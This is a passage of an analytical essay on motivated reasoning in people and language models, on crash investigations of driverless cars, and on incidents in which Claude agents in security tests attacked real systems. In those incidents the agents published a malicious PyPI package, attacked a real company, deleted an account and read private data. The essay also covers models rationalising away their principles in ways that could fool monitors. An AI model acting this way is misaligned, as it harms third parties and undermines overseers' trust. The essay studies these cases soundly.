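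Huang's ratings allow a limited comparison of the first kind. Most of the models' ratings put the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis in a broadly similar order, from those where they most favoured the rule to those where they most favoured the greater good. Gemini 3 Flash's order was clearly different and stayed consistent across forms of the question. This suggests that the model weighs some considerations differently from the others, but the order does not show which ones.

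A language model internally represents each phrase as a long list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Schramowski and colleagues, whose work Oh and Demberg cite, found that in models such as GPT-3, the further a phrase lay in a particular direction in this space, the more acceptable people tended to rate what it described.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a match along one direction is a weak kind of similarity. The model and the people rank acts from bad to good in much the same order, but they could still group those acts into different kinds. A study of Delphi, a model fine-tuned on moral questions, is also mentioned by Oh and Demberg and suggests that its judgements reflect liberal Western views and rank autonomy above community and divinity. Somebody from another culture might accept the same three categories but rank them differently.

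## Experiments on how language models weigh unwelcome evidence

An agent that gathers its own evidence, unlike a respondent to a written case, may find facts that count against a conclusion it already favours. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to such facts. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined a motive as any wish, desire or preference about how a person's reasoning turns out. She distinguished accuracy goals, where the person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

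According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that the search was one-sided, so they feel objective.

In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. Men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so the heavy consumers' doubts probably came from what they stood to lose.

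Most studies had no comparison group of people with no stake in the conclusion. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side was more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted its view. They may have been defending a view they cared about, but as Kunda acknowledged, the contrary study may also have seemed less plausible to them because of what they already believed.

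### Why the same evidence can justify different conclusions

The second explanation does not require bias. Suppose a nursing home monitor reports that the woman in the armchair has fainted. There is a 60% chance that the monitor works, in which case it is always right. If it is faulty, it reports "fainted" or "asleep" with equal probability. The chance of a "fainted" report is therefore 0.8 if she has fainted and 0.2 if she is asleep. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

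Under Bayes' theorem, an agent should multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio (the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false). Suppose Robot A starts with a probability of 0.5 that a woman has fainted. Robot B starts with 0.05, perhaps because it used to work in a home where residents rarely fainted.

| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
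|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Robot B | 0.05 | 1/19 | 1/19 × 4 = 4/19 | 4/23 ≈ 0.17 |

Both robots accept the same evidence and give it the same weight, but A now thinks she has probably fainted, while B thinks she probably hasn't.

They also come to disagree about the monitor. A still gives it a 60% chance of working, but B's estimate falls to about 13%, because B expects most reports of fainting to be false alarms from a faulty device. B has followed Bayes' theorem exactly, though an observer might suspect bias because B began to doubt the monitor just after an unwelcome report. The critics of the capital punishment studies could have been reasoning the same way.

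A biased robot would give the report the wrong weight. For example, it might treat the report as worthless and stay at 0.05. An observer can't detect this from the robot's credences without knowing the right likelihood ratio, which is rarely available outside invented examples. Little (2021) showed in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, in a natural mathematical model of belief, anyone swayed by directional motives has an unbiased counterpart with different starting beliefs who would reach the same conclusions from any evidence.

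The two faults need different repairs. B's credence of 0.17 is only as well justified as the 0.05 it started from, and a nurse could correct it by telling B how often residents faint in this home. But a robot that discounts unwelcome reports might discount the nurse's figure too. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) similarly argue in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people can reasonably judge new evidence by their old beliefs only if they formed those beliefs reasonably.

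Some experiments on people do separate motives from prior beliefs. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one by Michael Thaler. He asked participants for a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to exceed or fall below. A source that might be wrong then told them either that the answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. Like robot A, participants started with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility, so the message gave them no reason to change their trust in the source. They still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

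Little and Nunnari's own test varies the order of information, which should not affect an unbiased person's final belief. In the first study, participants judged proposals from real American ballots. Learning which party's politicians backed a proposal affected their judgments no more when it came before the reasons for or against the proposal than when it came after. In a second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side first, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue a side seems to have biased how participants read the information more than party loyalty did.

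### AI agents that analyse the same data under different names

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents the same data under different descriptions. Yang distinguishes three levels of behaviour. In a framing effect, the agent's conclusion changes with the description. In a prior-aligned framing effect, it changes in the direction of the agent's earlier beliefs, as it did for robots A and B. In motivated reasoning, the agent also searches for, uses or evaluates evidence selectively, in ways that favour the conclusion its earlier beliefs support.

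In the medical task, the agents wrote and ran their own analyses of 20,000 invented patient records to determine whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled regular alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X", but the numbers were the same each time. Yang had earlier asked the agents to compare the three claims in pairs, and all four rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

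In the first version of the data, the exposure was harmful. An agent could find this by adjusting for how patients differed before the exposure. But if it also adjusted for clinic visits and medicines recorded afterwards, much of the harm would seem to disappear, because these can be consequences of the exposure. In the second version, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake could make it look harmful. The table shows how much more often each agent found harm from alcohol than from vaccination, and how often it preferred the mistaken analysis. Each percentage comes from 50 runs.

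| Agent | Real harm: gap in conclusions | Real harm: mistaken analysis (alcohol / vaccination) | No harm: gap in conclusions | No harm: mistaken analysis (alcohol / vaccination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 6% / 66% | 24 points | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 0% / 8% | 44 points | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 40% / 72% | 56 points | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0% / 0% | 6 points | 0% / 0% |

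Three of the four agents clearly leaned towards their prior in both versions. Yang found effects in the same direction when the agents looked for fraud in an election labelled American or Venezuelan, and when they forecast an invasion of Taiwan or Cyprus. These three tasks took 1,800 runs, and the harmless version of the medical data took another 600.

Yang compares the two medical versions to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of a prior. An agent might analyse vaccination and alcohol differently because it believes that clinic visits mean something different after a vaccination than after years of drinking, but that difference should appear in both versions. A motivated agent would make the mistake more often for vaccination in the version where the mistake hides harm, and more often for alcohol in the version where it creates the appearance of harm.

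GLM-5.2 fits the second description. Gemini also fits it, but there is little evidence, with four runs against none in the first version and six against none in the second. Claude strongly favoured the mistaken analysis for vaccination in the first version but never chose it in the second.

Yang also counted the commands each agent ran after it first fitted the correct analysis. When that analysis showed real harm, all four agents ran more commands for vaccination than for alcohol. Claude averaged 4.5 for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol. When the analysis showed no harm, three of the four ran more for alcohol, though Claude's difference was tiny. This is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a careful analyst also double-checks surprising results, which are more likely than expected ones to contain mistakes.

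The choice of analysis is better evidence, but it does not rule out an unbiased explanation either. Robot B distrusted the monitor because of what it reported, and an analyst who is nearly certain that vaccines do not cause throat cancer has a similar reason to distrust a finding that they do. That could justify doubts about the data, but it is a poor reason to prefer a flawed analysis. The agents could have recognised the flaw, because their data dictionary described both variables as measured during follow-up. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right.

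Much of the gap also came from something other than the choice of analysis. Gemini's gap was 70 points, so it must have found vaccination harmless in at least 70% of runs, but it preferred the mistaken analysis in only 8%. In at least 62% of runs, it therefore preferred a different analysis and still concluded that vaccination was harmless. In the version without harm, Claude reported nearly the same average effect for both exposures, yet it concluded that alcohol was harmful in 24% of runs and never concluded that vaccination was. A prior applied when the model draws its conclusion would produce this pattern.

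That may be good reasoning, since alcohol does cause throat cancer and there is no good evidence that COVID-19 vaccines do. But a user who asks what a dataset shows may get an answer that partly reflects what the agent already believed. If the user then combines that answer with their own similar beliefs, those beliefs count twice.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent but not always the most accurate. In the version where vaccination was harmless, it wrongly concluded in 26% of runs that vaccination caused cancer, while Claude never did. Claude avoided this error because of its prior, which also led it to make errors when the harm was real.

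What Yang measured beforehand is also uncertain. Developers may have trained these models to avoid spreading false claims about vaccines, so an agent might be reluctant to report that a vaccine is harmful, whatever it would otherwise estimate. This reluctance would also affect the paired comparisons, and it would be closer than a belief is to a motive in Kunda's sense.

Researchers can also look for bias without knowing the right answer. If you can predict that an hour's thought will make you more confident of a claim, you should be more confident already, so an ideal reasoner's changes of mind are unpredictable from its starting point. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 against this standard by fitting the equation

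change in credence = M × starting credence + constant

An ideal reasoner would have an M of about 0. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 tends to gain 0.05 more in each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.3. M was positive in 51 of the 54 setups where models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum.

He and colleagues had another model estimate each credence from the text, so a model that merely worded its opening cautiously and its conclusion firmly would also get a positive score. Style is unlikely to fully explain the scores, because set-ups with scores further from zero also tended to make worse forecasts. Even so, a positive score does not establish a motive. The models may have started with credences that were too cautious and then moved them in the right direction by reasoning, without evaluating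 any piece of evidence unfairly.

### Models that justify what training rewarded

The agents in Yang's experiment already had leanings, but in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, its leanings through training. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In each of four others, they rewarded it for consistently recommending one type of option, either the safer one, the riskier one, the immediate payoff or the later payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every question and learned from the best and worst.

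Howe and Carroll then gave the trained model new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly explained them away in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one case, it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

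To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated) and told it to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the two researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale. The two sets of scores were within one point of each other in 46 cases, including 27 exact matches, but in one case one rater gave a 1 and the other a 5. Howe and Carroll also reduced the scale to two categories and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they divided the scale.

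The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from one setting and one round of training. Agreement also shows only that the judge and the researcher applied the concept the same way. Both could probably tell from the reasoning that the model was about to break its principles, and the ratings closely followed how often it broke them. The scale may partly measure disobedience. Asking judges to rate each argument without its conclusion would help separate disobedience from the concept the scale is meant to measure.

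The instructions may also have encouraged rationalisation. In four of the five settings, they told the model to give its own view of the correct answer first and then work through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told it to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. They ran each experiment once, on one small model.

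The strongest part of the design is that the researchers created preferences both for and against risk. The model rewarded for caution produced justifications for disregarding instructions to take risks, and the model rewarded for taking risks did the same with instructions to be cautious. Both started as the same model, so the difference came from the reward. Researchers seldom have this much control over what human participants want, although Little and Nunnari came close by assigning them a side to argue. Justifications like the models' can also mislead an automated monitor into approving conduct it would otherwise flag.

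### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Kunda's definition of motivated reasoning requires a wish, desire or preference, while Yang's requires only a conclusion that the agent's prior supports, which is closer to what psychologists call confirmation bias. Howe and Carroll describe a reasoner with "a desired outcome in mind", and they infer the desire from the model's training and its text.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use a fourth definition. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted a model as motivated if it switched to the hinted answer. One kind of hint was an expert's opinion, which is evidence, so someone unsure of the answer could reasonably follow it. But it would be wrong to then argue for the answer as if the hint had played no part. The main analysis included only chains of thought that did not mention the hint.

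Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a classifier on the internal activity of three small models. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether it would switch to a hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could after reading all of the reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, the classifier did better than GPT-5 nano. The early predictions suggest that the model's answer was often already likely before it wrote its argument. But the classifier may have detected only that the model was unsure about the question, which would also make the model more likely to follow a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes such tests, arguing that hints make written reasoning look less faithful to the model's real process than it is.

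Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning can contain motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll point out that a model might accurately write down each step of a process that favoured one conclusion throughout. Comparing the text with the process would then reveal no mismatch.

Direct comparisons with people have so far not shown that language models reproduce human motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one of the original studies, people moved towards their party's position on an energy law after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation. Across the conditions of each study, no model's opinions followed the human pattern closely, and the highest correlation was 0.53. Seven of the models left too many questions unanswered to be compared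 with people on every study.

A model has no party to be loyal to, so these cues may have given it no reason to prefer a conclusion. The result counts against the idea that models imitate human partisanship whenever a prompt would provoke it in people. It provides little evidence about leanings that a model gets from its own training, the kind Yang and Howe and Carroll studied.

Several experiments could test whether a model weighs unwelcome evidence through a human-like process or only produces text that resembles the result of one. Researchers could apply Thaler's method by choosing claims to which a model gives a credence of 0.5, then training it to favour one answer without changing that credence. If the model then rated a source as more reliable for supporting that answer, its prior could not explain the difference. Researchers could also make an agent choose its analysis before seeing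 any results. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto used a similar method on people in a 2024 experiment. They hid a study's results from some of the participants who rated its methods, and found that both prior beliefs and goals biased the ratings.

Kunda's theory also predicts that people give up a conclusion they want when they cannot build a respectable case for it. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly when the mistaken analysis became harder to defend. After Yang told it which effect to estimate and made clearer that the clinic visits and medicines came after the exposure, its gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 points to 54. But the gap would also have narrowed if GLM-5.2 had misunderstood the task at first and relied on its prior when in doubt.

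A model that passed all these tests would be motivated in a functional sense, because the conclusion it favoured would control which evidence it looked for and believed. The tests would not show whether it also wanted anything, as Kunda's caffeine drinkers wanted to be healthy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids that question by using the term "biased reasoning" for a closely related pattern in incidents involving its own agents.

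## Crash investigations of driverless cars

In the experiments so far, researchers prepared the text or data that the models worked on, but a driverless car has to produce its own description of its surroundings. After a crash, investigators can often compare that description with the real scene to determine whether the sensors failed to supply data or the software misinterpreted the data it had.

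### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

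The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and the goal it assigned to objects of that kind. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

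Radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away. The later labels came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
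| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans to slow gradually |

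The woman was crossing the road from left to right, but the system discarded the record of her movement each time it relabeled her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to pass on her right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that route was no longer possible. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed from 44 mph mainly because it was approaching a planned turn.

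The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and in one passage the NTSB writes that this was because she was not at a crosswalk. But its fuller description of the design suggests that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to give them the goal of crossing the road there. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

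The car reported no sensor faults and tracked the woman until the impact. Her successive positions showed that something was crossing the road, whatever it was. If everything the sensors recorded counts as the car's evidence, its conduct was unjustified as well as incorrect.

Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating faster than 7 m/s² (0.71 g). It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

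A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

- at the software's limit of 7 m/s², about 27 metres
- at 0.92 g, which Tempe police determined the Volvo could achieve on that road, about 21 metres

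Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of her. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably much more slowly.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the two systems' braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

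The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. It also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails, and that Uber had not guarded against this. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

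The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's conduct as contributing factors. She had crossed in front of an approaching car, and a blood test found a high level of methamphetamine.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The company also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and stopped the car in time. But Uber wrote the software after studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a situation Uber had not anticipated.

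### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Luu's notes on a law firm's review of the case. She was injured but survived.

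Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the first car hit her. After that, according to Carrier Management (2024), the taxi failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

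The second error was that the taxi classified the collision as a side impact, according to Exponent's findings as quoted in Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. The taxi therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is usually a cautious response to a minor side impact, because it clears the lane and makes a second crash less likely. Here it was harmful because somebody was under the car. The software gave this collision the same label as a scraped door, so it could not respond to the two differently, as the proof about shared representations implies. But it could have stayed where it was, which would have blocked the lane but been acceptable in both cases.

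In the Cruise case, the taxi lacked information about the woman's position after the impact, though it had tracked her accurately moments before, and it also misinterpreted the contact itself. A human driver who saw somebody land in front of the car and then disappear would suspect she was underneath it. It is unclear whether Cruise's software could have made that inference. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants.

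After the crash, Cruise's staff were not candid with regulators, a separate mistake that no fault in the taxi's categories could explain. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise's own statement, one reason the department gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel criticised the company for assuming that a video of the accident would give regulators all the information they needed.

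### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

When an American school bus is loading or unloading children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers generally have to stop. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after the media reported that a driverless Waymo taxi had driven around such a bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the taxi came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past its stop arm.

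In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for a school bus, then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, the software in some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and the cars drove on to get out of the way.

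The Waymo cars had the data they needed to stop for school buses, but their software misjudged how they were affecting traffic and then gave too much weight to staying out of the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

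*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. This is more than Waymo counted, but the totals are compatible because Waymo included only citations it had traced to this particular fault. The difference suggests that the cars may also have passed buses for other reasons.

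In one of the later incidents, a remote assistant gave a driverless taxi a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo taxi that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

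This taxi had a suitable category, sent a human assistant a question about the relevant fact and waited for a reply. The assistant's false answer then led it to do the wrong thing. The case shows a limit of asking a human when in doubt, an approach that seemed attractive for the care robot. Designers could reduce the risk by making the car wait for a second confirmation when the answer conflicts with its camera data. The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant answered "No" or what the probable cause was.

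In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that period.

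Another Waymo collision was closer to a pure case of missing data. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said publicly that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. If Waymo's account is right, better labels would not have helped, because the child was hidden. The car could only have driven more slowly in case a child was there. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

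### What an investigation can establish

Investigators can use detailed logs to correct a misleading first impression. NTSB investigators visited the Tempe site at the hour of the crash and found that visibility was considerably better than in the dashcam video. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. The investigators also ruled out mechanical defects. They could say with confidence what the software had registered at each moment, which is much harder to establish for a human driver.

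Ranking the causes is harder. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the death, and a second operator might have too. Removing any one of several causes can prevent a crash, so identifying one does not show that the others mattered less. It also does not show who deserves blame, which the NTSB does not assign.

Investigations of single crashes also cannot show how often a system fails. Waymo says that its cars safely navigate thousands of encounters with school buses every week. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, because the rate of violations cannot be calculated without that figure. The cars' record must also be compared with that of human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo taxi did.

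Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Uber supplied the logs to the NTSB, Waymo wrote its own recall notice, and Cruise paid for both reviews of its conduct. News coverage adds errors. Luu compared five news stories with the Quinn Emanuel report and concluded that the reporters on four of them had probably not read it. Much of the public account of Exponent's findings comes from such stories, so its details are less certain than the Tempe timeline.

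### Engineering faults and moral choices

One could call all these cases engineering faults rather than ethical failures. Each error has a technical explanation, and the companies responded with technical repairs. Nobody programmed a car to hurt anyone, and if Francis and Karhu are right that machines have no obligations, the cars could not have breached any. Designers also cannot foresee everything. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge (2026) that without some understanding of what might happen, "it's hard to know what to design around."

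A critic can reply that the choice of categories was itself a decision about whom to protect. Uber's software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near crosswalks. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the Tempe report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. The software therefore made the least provision for people crossing where most pedestrian deaths occur.

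Ignorance does not excuse this gap. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. On a capacity-based view of blame, these facts count heavily against the company, because its engineers could easily have learned what its operators already knew. Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

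The braking delay was also a choice about how much extra risk pedestrians should bear to avoid false alarms. Needless emergency braking endangers the car's occupants and the drivers behind it, while a delay in a real emergency mostly endangers people in front. Rear-end collisions were a real concern, since other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

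Uber could answer that it expected the operator to handle whatever the software missed. The NTSB also reports no discussion in which anyone decided that people crossing away from crosswalks mattered less, and harming someone does not turn an oversight into a decision. But Uber did decide to rely on the operator, and that decision became harder to defend after it removed the second operator and failed to check what the remaining one was doing.

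The critic's argument fits Waymo's original fault less well. Waymo meant to help buses by keeping its cars out of their way, and the harmful behaviour appeared only after it changed a different part of the software. The recall notice contains no sign that anyone foresaw this.

Waymo's later conduct is easier to assess as a moral choice. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the company knew about the danger and was deciding how much risk children should bear while engineers improved the cars. The refusal could still be defensible if the people who would otherwise have driven Waymo's passengers illegally pass school buses more often than its cars do. Waymo's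 safety board reviewed figures on human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall notice does not include them.

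## Incidents in which AI agents took real systems for part of a test

A driverless car's logs record labels, speeds and predicted paths. An AI agent that runs on a language model also writes out its reasoning between actions, so investigators can read how it described its situation at each step. In 2026, Anthropic used such records to study four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Unlike Uber's software, which never labelled the woman in Tempe a pedestrian, the Claude models had the categories they needed. Some of them wrote at length about whether the systems they had reached were real, but they attacked those systems anyway.

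### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up computer network and find a piece of hidden data, the "flag". Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, so Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that block such work in its released products. Anthropic told the agents in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The instructions set no limits on where an agent could look for the flag.

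Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described three of the incidents. The company began looking for them after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

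In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document instructing the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

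Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its assigned target, a fictional company, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs, it attacked the real company's systems and took data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target, decided that neighbouring computers belonged to other contestants' exercises, and broke into one. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

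The fourth agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It later entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to act as intended. It said the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. If so, the models made the kind of honest mistake that would be excusable under Smith's theory of obligation.

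This reasoning had some merit. Designers of such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not strong evidence that an agent has left the exercise. Mythos 5 also wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued that this was not the real internet, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The year was correct, but a model trained on older text may mistake the true date for a future one.

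The account never fitted Opus 4.7, however. The July report itself said that this model had recognised the company as real and carried on.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that help justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company still held that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

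### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, Anthropic took the results that the agent's tools had returned during the incident and showed each one, without its context, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. The acting model's own reasoning clearly read them that way in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the other 27%. (If three cases are 1%, the analysis covered only about 300 actions of a run that had nearly 1,900.)

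The model could evidently recognise the signs. The gap does not prove that it weighed them unfairly, because the separate instances had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. An agent told this by its operator has good reason to start with a low credence that it is dealing with real systems, like the robot that rarely expected residents to faint. But its credence should not stay low after it sees many independent signs that the systems are real. If it starts at 1%, and each sign is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, four signs should raise its credence to 72%, and six should raise it to 98%.

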